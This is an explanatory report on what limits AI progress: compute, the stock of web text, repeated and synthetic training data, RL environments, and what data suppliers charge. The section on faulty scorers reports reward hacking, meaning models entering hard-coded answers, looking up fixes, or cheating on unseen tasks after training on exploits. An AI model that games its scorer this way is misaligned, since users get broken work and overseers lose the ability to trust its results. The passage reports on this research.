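# Data, methods and money as limits on AI progress, and what deployment revenue can do about them

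## What counts as a bottleneck, and the inputs to AI progress

Companies that develop large AI models need computing power, data, better algorithms, researchers, experiments and money. A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the others achieves little. Any forecast of AI progress depends on which inputs will run short, and when. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically because AI systems start to accelerate AI research.

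Developers also earn money from the models they have already released, and they can spend it on whatever they lack. Revenue might therefore remove some of the limits on their progress, but how many depends on what kinds of limits they are.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its development begins with pretraining. The model starts as little more than a vast set of adjustable numbers, which are used to predict the next fragment of a text. A program compares each prediction with the actual next fragment and adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. Over trillions of fragments, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

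In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and each attempt is scored by a program or against a written rubric. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The task, its setting and its scorer together form an RL environment, and somebody has to build each environment. Once training ends, the developer serves the model, which means running it for users. Serving brings in revenue but takes up chips that could otherwise be used for research.

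Pretraining uses existing text, while RL needs tasks that people or machines must create. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as RL, although larger pretraining runs still help.

Six inputs go into all this:

- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model;
- data, which covers text, images and code for pretraining, and demonstrations and RL environments for later training;
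- algorithms, the methods that turn compute and data into capability;
- researchers, who find better algorithms;
- experiments, which run on experimental compute, the computing power that goes into research runs rather than into a released model;
- money, which pays for the other five.

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms into one number, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method lets a developer match last year's model with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, and the same chips provide three times the effective compute. By one simple measure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell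 by a factor of 700 in seven years.

### Elasticity, substitutes and complements

Economists measure how much an input matters by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in output that follows a one per cent change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more data raises output by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. An input is a bottleneck when its own elasticity is high and the elasticities of the other inputs have fallen close to zero. This happens only when the input is scarce and the others cannot easily substitute for it.

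Take an output Y that depends on two equally weighted inputs, X₁ and X₂:

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and X₁ then rises tenfold while X₂ stays at 1.

With ρ = 1, the inputs are perfect substitutes and output is their average, (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, √(X₁·X₂), and output approaches √10, or about 3.2. With ρ = −1, the inputs are strong complements. Output is then 2/(1/10 + 1), or about 1.8, and no amount of X₁ can raise it above 2.

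| Case | ρ | Output after X₁ rises tenfold | Limit as X₁ grows forever | Elasticity of X₁ before | Elasticity of X₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 5.5 | none | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Cobb-Douglas | near 0 | 3.2 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong complements | −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

A research project with a week of coding followed by a week of waiting for a training run behaves like the bottom row. If an AI system makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 1.1 weeks instead of 2, which is 1.8 times as fast. After that, speeding up the coding further would barely help, while halving the wait would almost double the pace. Cunningham and colleagues use the same exponent for a training method with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up. If AI improves only one part, progress speeds up briefly and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other part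 too.

All three cases in the table start with an elasticity of 0.5, so a researcher who measured the effect of slightly more X₁ today would get the same result whether the inputs were substitutes or complements. The difference would appear only after the mix of inputs had shifted a long way. Using spending shares to estimate elasticities, a common shortcut, has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Company accounts can therefore be used to estimate current elasticities, but spending shares can change quickly once one input becomes abundant.

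### A ceiling, a drag or a price

Writers on AI use the word "bottleneck" for at least three situations, and money helps to a different degree in each.

A ceiling stops progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If that code already reaches 50% of the chip's potential, engineers can at most double its efficiency. The limit of 2 in the worked example is also a ceiling, but only while X₂ stays at 1.

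If X₂ instead grows by 10% a year, with X₁ already superabundant, output also grows by about 10% a year. Progress continues at the speed of the slowest necessary input. This is a drag on progress, and probably what most forecasters mean when they predict a slowdown.

In other cases the input is available to anyone who will pay, but its cost rises. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, extrapolated the growth of compute, power and data to 2030 in a report for Google DeepMind. It judged that each potential bottleneck could likely be overcome, in a scenario that assumes exponentially larger investment. On that account, scarce inputs raise costs, which a developer with enough revenue can pay. The developer can sometimes also shorten a drag by buying more of the slow input. It cannot buy its way past a true ceiling, though it may pay researchers to find a way around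 one.

Whether an input is a bottleneck also depends on the time period. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but said it may be missing some. This is good evidence against an imminent bottleneck at one company, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown that starts two years later. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Zvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

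### Where the inputs run into each other

The definition is harder to apply when one input is used to buy another. Developers spend much of their money on chips, so it is unclear whether a shortage of funds is distinct from a shortage of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of its findings, includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023.

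Elasticity gives a way to tell whether money or hardware is the bottleneck. If a developer receives an extra billion dollars and can rent more chips at the going price, it was short of money. If chip makers are already producing all they can and every rival has received an extra billion too, the price rises, nobody ends up with more chips, and the limit is hardware. The bottleneck can therefore differ between a company and the industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so each had plenty of other buyers it could outbid. That room to expand shrinks with time. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A buyer that grows faster than its market must take a larger share of it or pay more for each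 unit, and it cannot do either indefinitely.

A shortage of experiments is harder to diagnose, because researchers may have promising ideas but too few chips to test them, or idle chips and nothing worth testing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy test, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, with twice the compute and the same researchers, and with both doubled. If doubling compute alone would help a lot but doubling researchers alone would not, chips are scarce. If neither would help much alone but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are complements and the laboratory has them roughly in balance.

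AI systems that do research blur the line further, since they run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Such a company can buy something like researchers by buying hardware, at least for the parts of research that AI does well. If people still have to judge which experiments to run, their time becomes the scarce input, and buying more chips won't provide more of it.

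Effective compute also conceals a possible bottleneck. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains have been larger in large training runs. They illustrate the worry with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability C depends on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

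C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. With T at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until T grows. Nobody proposes that AI works exactly like this, but if the model is partly right, large improvements in algorithms would not have their full effect until more chips were available.

Data and algorithms overlap too. A team that learns to filter out worthless web pages has improved both its data and its method, and researchers disagree about whether to count this as progress in data or in algorithms. The classification matters less than whether the team would need more text, more skilled people or more compute to make another such improvement.

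### Two yardsticks of capability

To judge whether progress is slowing, forecasters mainly use two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 scored 126 on its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Epoch AI's table with 162.5. The top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. The 90% interval around Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166, so a gap of a point or two between rivals means little. Two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

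Index points can be converted roughly into training compute. Cunningham and colleagues take a slope of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of training compute from Epoch AI's data, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 15 more points. The frontier now gains close to that many points in a year from all inputs together.

The other yardstick is METR's time horizon, which measures capability by the length of task a model can handle. Evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task in a suite, then fit an S-shaped curve for each model that relates its chance of success to that human time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR regards measurements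 above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Both measures rest on tidy tasks with clear scores, and neither translates directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the two highest-scoring models on the ECI fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. For time horizons, the trend is also more reliable than the absolute values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. Tenfold increases in time horizon are not equally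 hard either, since *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The claim that revenue relieves the limits

On one view, which is hopeful or alarming depending on what one expects of faster AI, a successful industry can outgrow its bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable AI produces more revenue, revenue pays for more compute and data, and those inputs make the next models more capable. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one elasticity close to zero is enough to break it, however large the others are. The argument that the industry can outgrow its bottlenecks has four premises.

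1. Better systems earn more. A rise in capability has to bring in extra revenue, which it may fail to do if customers are content with cheaper models or if competition drives prices down.
2. The earnings reach research. Serving users costs money, and only what is left can pay for training and experiments. Investors complicate this step, because they can fund research long before revenue does, on the strength of revenue they expect.
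3. Money buys the scarce input. Chips and contractors have a price. An idea that nobody has had yet, or a regulator's permission, may not.
4. That input raises capability soon enough to matter. A data centre that opens after the trend has already bent, or a line of research that pays off in ten years, does not keep progress on its present course.

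## How much human text is left to train on

Pretraining has so far relied mostly on text that people put on the web for their own reasons, so cheaper chips don't make the supply grow faster. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. This gap matters only if models need more text as they grow and nothing else can replace that text.

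### Why larger models need more text

Researchers count text in tokens, the pieces a program splits it into before training. An English token averages about 0.8 words. Pretraining a model with N parameters (its adjustable numbers) on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) used over 400 training runs to find the best way to split compute between model size and training text, and concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Doubling both quadruples the compute, so a training run with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about the same compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion, but four times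 as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

The same experiments produced a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the text grows. The original constants turned out to be off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found a better fit. Hoffmann and colleagues then confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is:

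L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. The original constants implied about 70.

Suppose a developer has 15 trillion tokens, roughly the largest training dataset publicly known in 2024, and cannot get more. At 20 tokens per parameter, the matching model has 750 billion parameters. The corrected formula then gives these losses:

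| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 trillion | 15 trillion | 1× | 1.884 |
| 7.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 10× | 1.865 |
| 75 trillion | 15 trillion | 100× | 1.856 |
| unlimited | 15 trillion | unlimited | 1.849 |
| 7.5 trillion | 150 trillion | 100× | 1.847 |

With the text fixed, the first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.020, the second by 0.009 and the third by 0.004. Even an infinitely large model would do slightly worse than the model in the bottom row, which has ten times the text and needs only a hundred times the original compute. Fixed text therefore imposes a ceiling, as X₂ did in the earlier worked example. These differences are small, but so is the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, which is only about 0.02 by the formula.

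The effect of a text shortage on a model's loss is uncertain. At 15 trillion tokens, limited text adds 0.032 to the loss under the corrected formula, 0.072 under the original constants, and about 0.013 under the constants in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which refits 217 of the same runs. All three fits use models with roughly 16 billion parameters or fewer, so applying them to a model with trillions is a long extrapolation.

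### Estimates of the stock, and how they have fared

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they later revised with data up to 2024. They started with Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, so the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation accounts for the uncertainty in each figure and gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

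Much of that text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting their models. They then multiplied the usable text by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once, which gave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in about four years. The median forecast was that developers would use up the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than makes the best use of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve. This would bring the date forward by about a year.

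In a 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI reached a similar date with a shorter calculation. The indexed web held about 30 times as much text as the largest known dataset. A developer who used all of it would also want a model 30 times larger, and so would need 900 times the compute, which would take about five years to reach at fourfold annual growth. With images, video and audio added, the study estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. Epoch AI expected electricity to limit runs to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, so over most of that range power would limit training before data did.

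A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reported that public text could plausibly run out before 2027, while the published summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, expected it to last until at least 2027. Both predicted that training would stay on trend anyway, with the help of synthetic data or other media.

These forecasts have a mixed record. In the first version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). No slowdown followed, and the revised version gave a later date. The early forecast was too pessimistic partly because models trained on carefully filtered web pages turned out to perform as well as those trained on books and other curated sources.

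The revised forecast is harder to check because several leading developers keep the size of their datasets secret. A developer that had 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and kept to the trend would want about 86 trillion in 2026. By the same estimates, the usable part of the indexed web is between 50 and 200 trillion tokens. That developer might therefore already be repeating most of its text, or it might have about another year of new text.

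Much of the recent gain in benchmark scores comes from training that uses little human writing, so rising scores don't settle whether a shortage of human text is limiting progress. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, needed only tens of millions of human-made tokens for its reasoning training, from which it generated trillions more. Researchers still disagree about how serious the shortage is. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that data has already replaced compute as the bottleneck. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, think models may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

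### Training on the same text more than once

The cheapest substitute for new text is the old text again. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repetition loses its value. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, while an identical model made a single pass over 178 billion. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. Their fitted formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, D′:

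D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. Four passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The same study also found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of text, even on tests of ordinary language alone.

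The Muennighoff formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model that trains on the same passages too often starts to fit their quirks and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for this. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so repetition raises it most for large models with little text. They then used each formula to choose a model for 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Muennighoff formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes. Theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted new text better, with a perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 17.7 against 19.3.

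Better training methods delay overfitting. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on compute. They raised weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that the combined method would match the standard one with 5.17 times less text. Averaging many models would normally make serving expensive, but they trained a single model to imitate the combined output of eight others of the same size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

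In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) got more out of repeated text by reducing the batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens, smaller batches raised the number of useful passes through the text from 8 to 20. Shuffling documents into new sequences on every pass, along with changing how the model represents tokens, raised it to 32. But small batches require many more updates, which must be done one after another. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach its best result.

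Extra chips can shorten each step only up to a point, so money does not fully solve this problem. A developer in a hurry can use larger batches and accept a worse model. In Min's experiments, the improved recipe lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.946 with small batches and to 3.030 with large ones, so large batches gave a little over half the gain without the extreme wait.

These experiments used between 200 million and 178 billion unique tokens, a small fraction of a frontier dataset. Even if a fivefold saving in data held in full at that scale, dataset growth of 2.4-fold a year would offset it in less than two years.

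### Images, video and private text

The web also holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, which adds about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the indexed web's text. This figure depends heavily on how images and video are encoded. Chameleon, a model that handles both images and text, used 1,024 tokens per image. At that rate, the same images would count as 47 times as many tokens without containing any more information.

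The value of pictures as training data depends on how much they help a model reason or write code, and there is little evidence on that. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments by Aghajanyan and colleagues in which training on text improved results on other media, and vice versa, when the mix was even. Epoch AI mentions similar results for speech, but says there is too little research to tell whether such transfer will be useful at scale. It still thinks that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data. At the same 2.4-fold annual growth, that would make the data last about 15 months longer.

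Private text could similarly extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone exhaustion by only about a year and a half. Nobody could use all of it, because it belongs to rival companies, most of it is probably worse than ordinary web text, and training on people's private messages would be a grave breach of privacy.

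### Text written by models

Models can also write their own training text. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. In the most thorough test of such text in pretraining, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. They used a small model to rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers, and to write new textbook chapters from keywords.

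Rewritten pages alone were no better than the originals, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the dataset was large. Textbook chapters alone did clearly worse than web text, though a one-third share eventually helped. The comparison text was unfiltered web data, so some of the advantage may come from cleaning, and a developer with a well-filtered dataset might gain less. The benefits also tended to shrink as models grew. Because rewriting starts from human text, it can extend the supply but not replace it.

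A more serious worry is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of earlier models over several generations and found that the results became more uniform and less realistic. To see why, suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in a million, and each new model trains on a million sentences written by its predecessor. The chance that the phrase is missing from the first batch is 37%, and once it is missing, no later model can learn it. Uncommon facts and styles disappear in the same way over the generations.

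This experiment replaces the human text each time, which no sensible developer would do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added each generation's output to it, and the models did not collapse. That is encouraging for anyone who has archived human text from the web, but it shows only that synthetic text need not do harm. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that accumulating data in this way does not make the models better from one generation to the next.

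Some theorists are more pessimistic. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, even a small share of synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of further data can remove. *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that a share as small as 0.1% can halt progress. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from that result but identifies conditions in which synthetic data helps. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten text at foreseeable scales, although their textbook mixtures showed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. The theory and the experiments can both be right if the permanent error is smaller than the errors today's models still make. But Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic text, so their results cannot show what happens after five.

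Model collapse is less of a threat where a program can check the output. A developer can generate a thousand solutions to a programming problem, run them all and keep those that pass the tests. The test results add information that the model's text did not contain. This works well for mathematics and code, but much less obviously for history or law.

### What a developer can buy

Paying people to write new training text is expensive for the amount it produces. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, already holds a comparable amount of text. Paying people to write makes sense only for small quantities of specialised material, such as expert demonstrations.

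Licences for existing text are much cheaper. OpenAI has signed agreements with Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *TIME* and Vox Media, among others. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million over two to three years. Using text without permission can cost more. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over about 500,000 pirated books. Anthropic now spends about six times the settlement amount on compute and infrastructure every quarter.

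So a large developer can afford to license the books, but they would add little text. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, half a million books contain 50 billion tokens, or a third of one per cent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Licences matter more for quality. Epoch AI expects copyright to have little effect on the total amount of text available, but thinks it could restrict access to books and reputable journalism, which are among the best sources.

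Compute is the more useful purchase. It can be used for repeated passes over the same text, for averaging several models and for rewriting web pages. Epoch AI's 2024 study also roughly estimated the compute needed to generate an entire pretraining dataset. A model that reasons step by step can match the output of one trained with ten times the compute, but takes ten times as much compute to run. Using it to write the larger model's training text would take about as much compute as training that model, which doubles the total. At fourfold annual growth in compute, a doubling takes six months. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative because nobody had yet shown that the technique works for pretraining a frontier model.

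## Expert demonstrations and training tasks

The web holds millions of finished documents but few records of how people produced them. A model can train on ten thousand company valuations without seeing an analyst notice that the totals don't match and find the mistake. After pretraining, developers therefore use material made for the purpose. A demonstration shows an expert doing a task step by step, and the model learns to imitate it. In an RL environment, the model attempts the task itself. Developers can buy both, so revenue could relieve this shortage more directly than the shortage of web text.

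### Quantity, quality and coverage

In a 2026 article on data bottlenecks, the research organisation Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer lacks quantity when it has too few examples of the right kind, quality when its examples teach the right skill to too low a standard, and coverage when it has no examples of the skill at all.

A financial model is a spreadsheet that a bank uses to value a company or to work out whether it could repay the debt from a takeover. Suppose an AI developer has 500 of these spreadsheets, all made by business students. If they are sound, the developer may only need more of them, and a program that varies the companies and figures could help. If the students forecast badly, another 50,000 of their spreadsheets would be little use, and the developer has to hire bankers. Even a banker's spreadsheet leaves out the order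 in which she built it, the assumptions she dropped and the checks she made, so somebody must record her at work to capture those.

OpenAI has paid for this kind of material in an effort code-named Project Mercury. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build Excel models for deals such as stock-market listings and restructurings. Applicants sat a 20-minute interview with a chatbot, a test on financial statements and a modelling test. OpenAI expected one model a week from each contractor, who fixed any problems a reviewer raised before the model went into OpenAI's systems.

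Forethought points out that models learning to do AI research have plenty of code to train on but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Drew reports in *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* that some AI researchers now record themselves at work to fill this gap.

### How an RL environment works

For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. A spreadsheet task goes through roughly these steps:

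1. Engineers build the setting. They make a working copy of a spreadsheet program and define what the model can do in it, such as typing in cells or running code.
2. A specialist writes the task, which consists of a file of raw figures and an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region. One copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks.
3. The specialist adds a scorer. Here a program can compare the model's table with a correct one. Where several answers would be acceptable, a language model grades the attempt against a written rubric.
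4. Another expert solves the task without seeing the answer, which proves that it is possible. Testers also look for ways to get a high score without doing the work.
5. The developer has the model attempt the task many times, often 64 or 128.
6. Training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and the steps in the worse ones less likely.
7. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task and move on to harder ones.

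The model learns from the differences between attempts. Suppose 4 out of 64 attempts succeed, with a success scoring 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.0625, so each success is 0.9375 above average and each failure is 0.0625 below. Training pushes the model strongly towards what it did in the four successes. If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

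This is why several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2–3% of the time. A batch of 64 attempts has an 80% chance of including at least one success if the pass rate is 2.5%, but only a 27% chance if it is 0.5%. A task that suits this year's model may be too easy for next year's, so developers have to keep buying new ones.

A model learns little from each attempt at a task, even one of the right difficulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in RL it may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it receives a pass-or-fail score. That score carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.17 bits on average when the pass rate is 2.5%. Forethought notes that scoring the intermediate steps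 as well would let a model learn much more from each task, though a developer could make that gain only once.

Demonstrations avoid part of this problem because a model can imitate even a single good example. They therefore suit work that experts can do but nobody can score reliably. Developers can also get demonstrations from RL itself by saving the successful attempts and training later models on them.

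Developers began with mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers easily. A mathematics task often needs only a problem and its solution, without a software environment. For programming, a public code repository may already contain a bug, its fix and tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Demand has since moved towards office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, where a program can still check the result. It is much harder to score whether a banker's growth forecast is sensible. For such judgements, suppliers hire professionals to write rubrics, which *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* describes as guides to what counts as a good answer.

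### When the scorer is wrong

Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, whether or not the designer intended it. If the scorer for a valuation task checks only the final figure, a model could calculate that figure elsewhere and type it into the cell without any formulas. The attempt would get full marks, so training would make the shortcut more likely. But when a banker later changes the interest rate in the spreadsheet, the valuation won't update.

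Researchers call this reward hacking. In coding tasks, for instance, a model can look up the fix in a later version of the same project. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a scorer robust.

Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for RL environments, produced the effect deliberately. It had a model write short texts on the benefits of exercise and scored them against the rules in the prompt, but a hidden part of the score also rewarded the word "silver". The model started using the word without being asked to.

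Cheating learned in training can also spread to new tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* trained two openly available models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on explicit examples of cheating in programming tasks and then tested them on 13 kinds of exploit they had not seen. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. No developer would include such examples on purpose, but a batch of cheap tasks with weak scorers could supply similar ones and leave a model worse than it was.

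### Suppliers, prices and spending

Start-ups such as Mechanize specialise in RL tasks. Older data companies, including Surge AI, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell RL environments too. AI developers also build environments in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

| Purchase | Typical price | Source |
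|---|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One RL task | $200–2,000, rarely up to $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use of an environment or task | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |
| An hour of a Mercor contractor's time, on average | $95 | *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor* |
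| An hour of a Project Mercury banker's time | $150 | El Chmouri |

Mercor shows how fast the market has grown. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

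Mercor passes on 60–70% of its billings, more than $4 million a day, to the people doing the work, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At $95 an hour, that would buy about 42,000 hours of work a day. Relying on one supplier carries risks. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach.

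Total spending on training data is much less certain. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 investigation, put it at over $10 billion for that year, mostly from about five companies, based on rough estimates from investors and insiders. Suppliers' figures suggest this may be too high. Mercor's 2025 revenue was below $614 million, and Forethought cites reports of around $1 billion for Surge, so other suppliers and in-house teams would have to account for more than $8 billion. Anthropic's accounts set an upper limit for one buyer. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, of which $7.33 billion went on compute and infrastructure. That left about $5.3 billion for salaries, marketing, data and everything else.

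The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments alone in the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A billion dollars a year would be about 8% of that compute spending, annualized.

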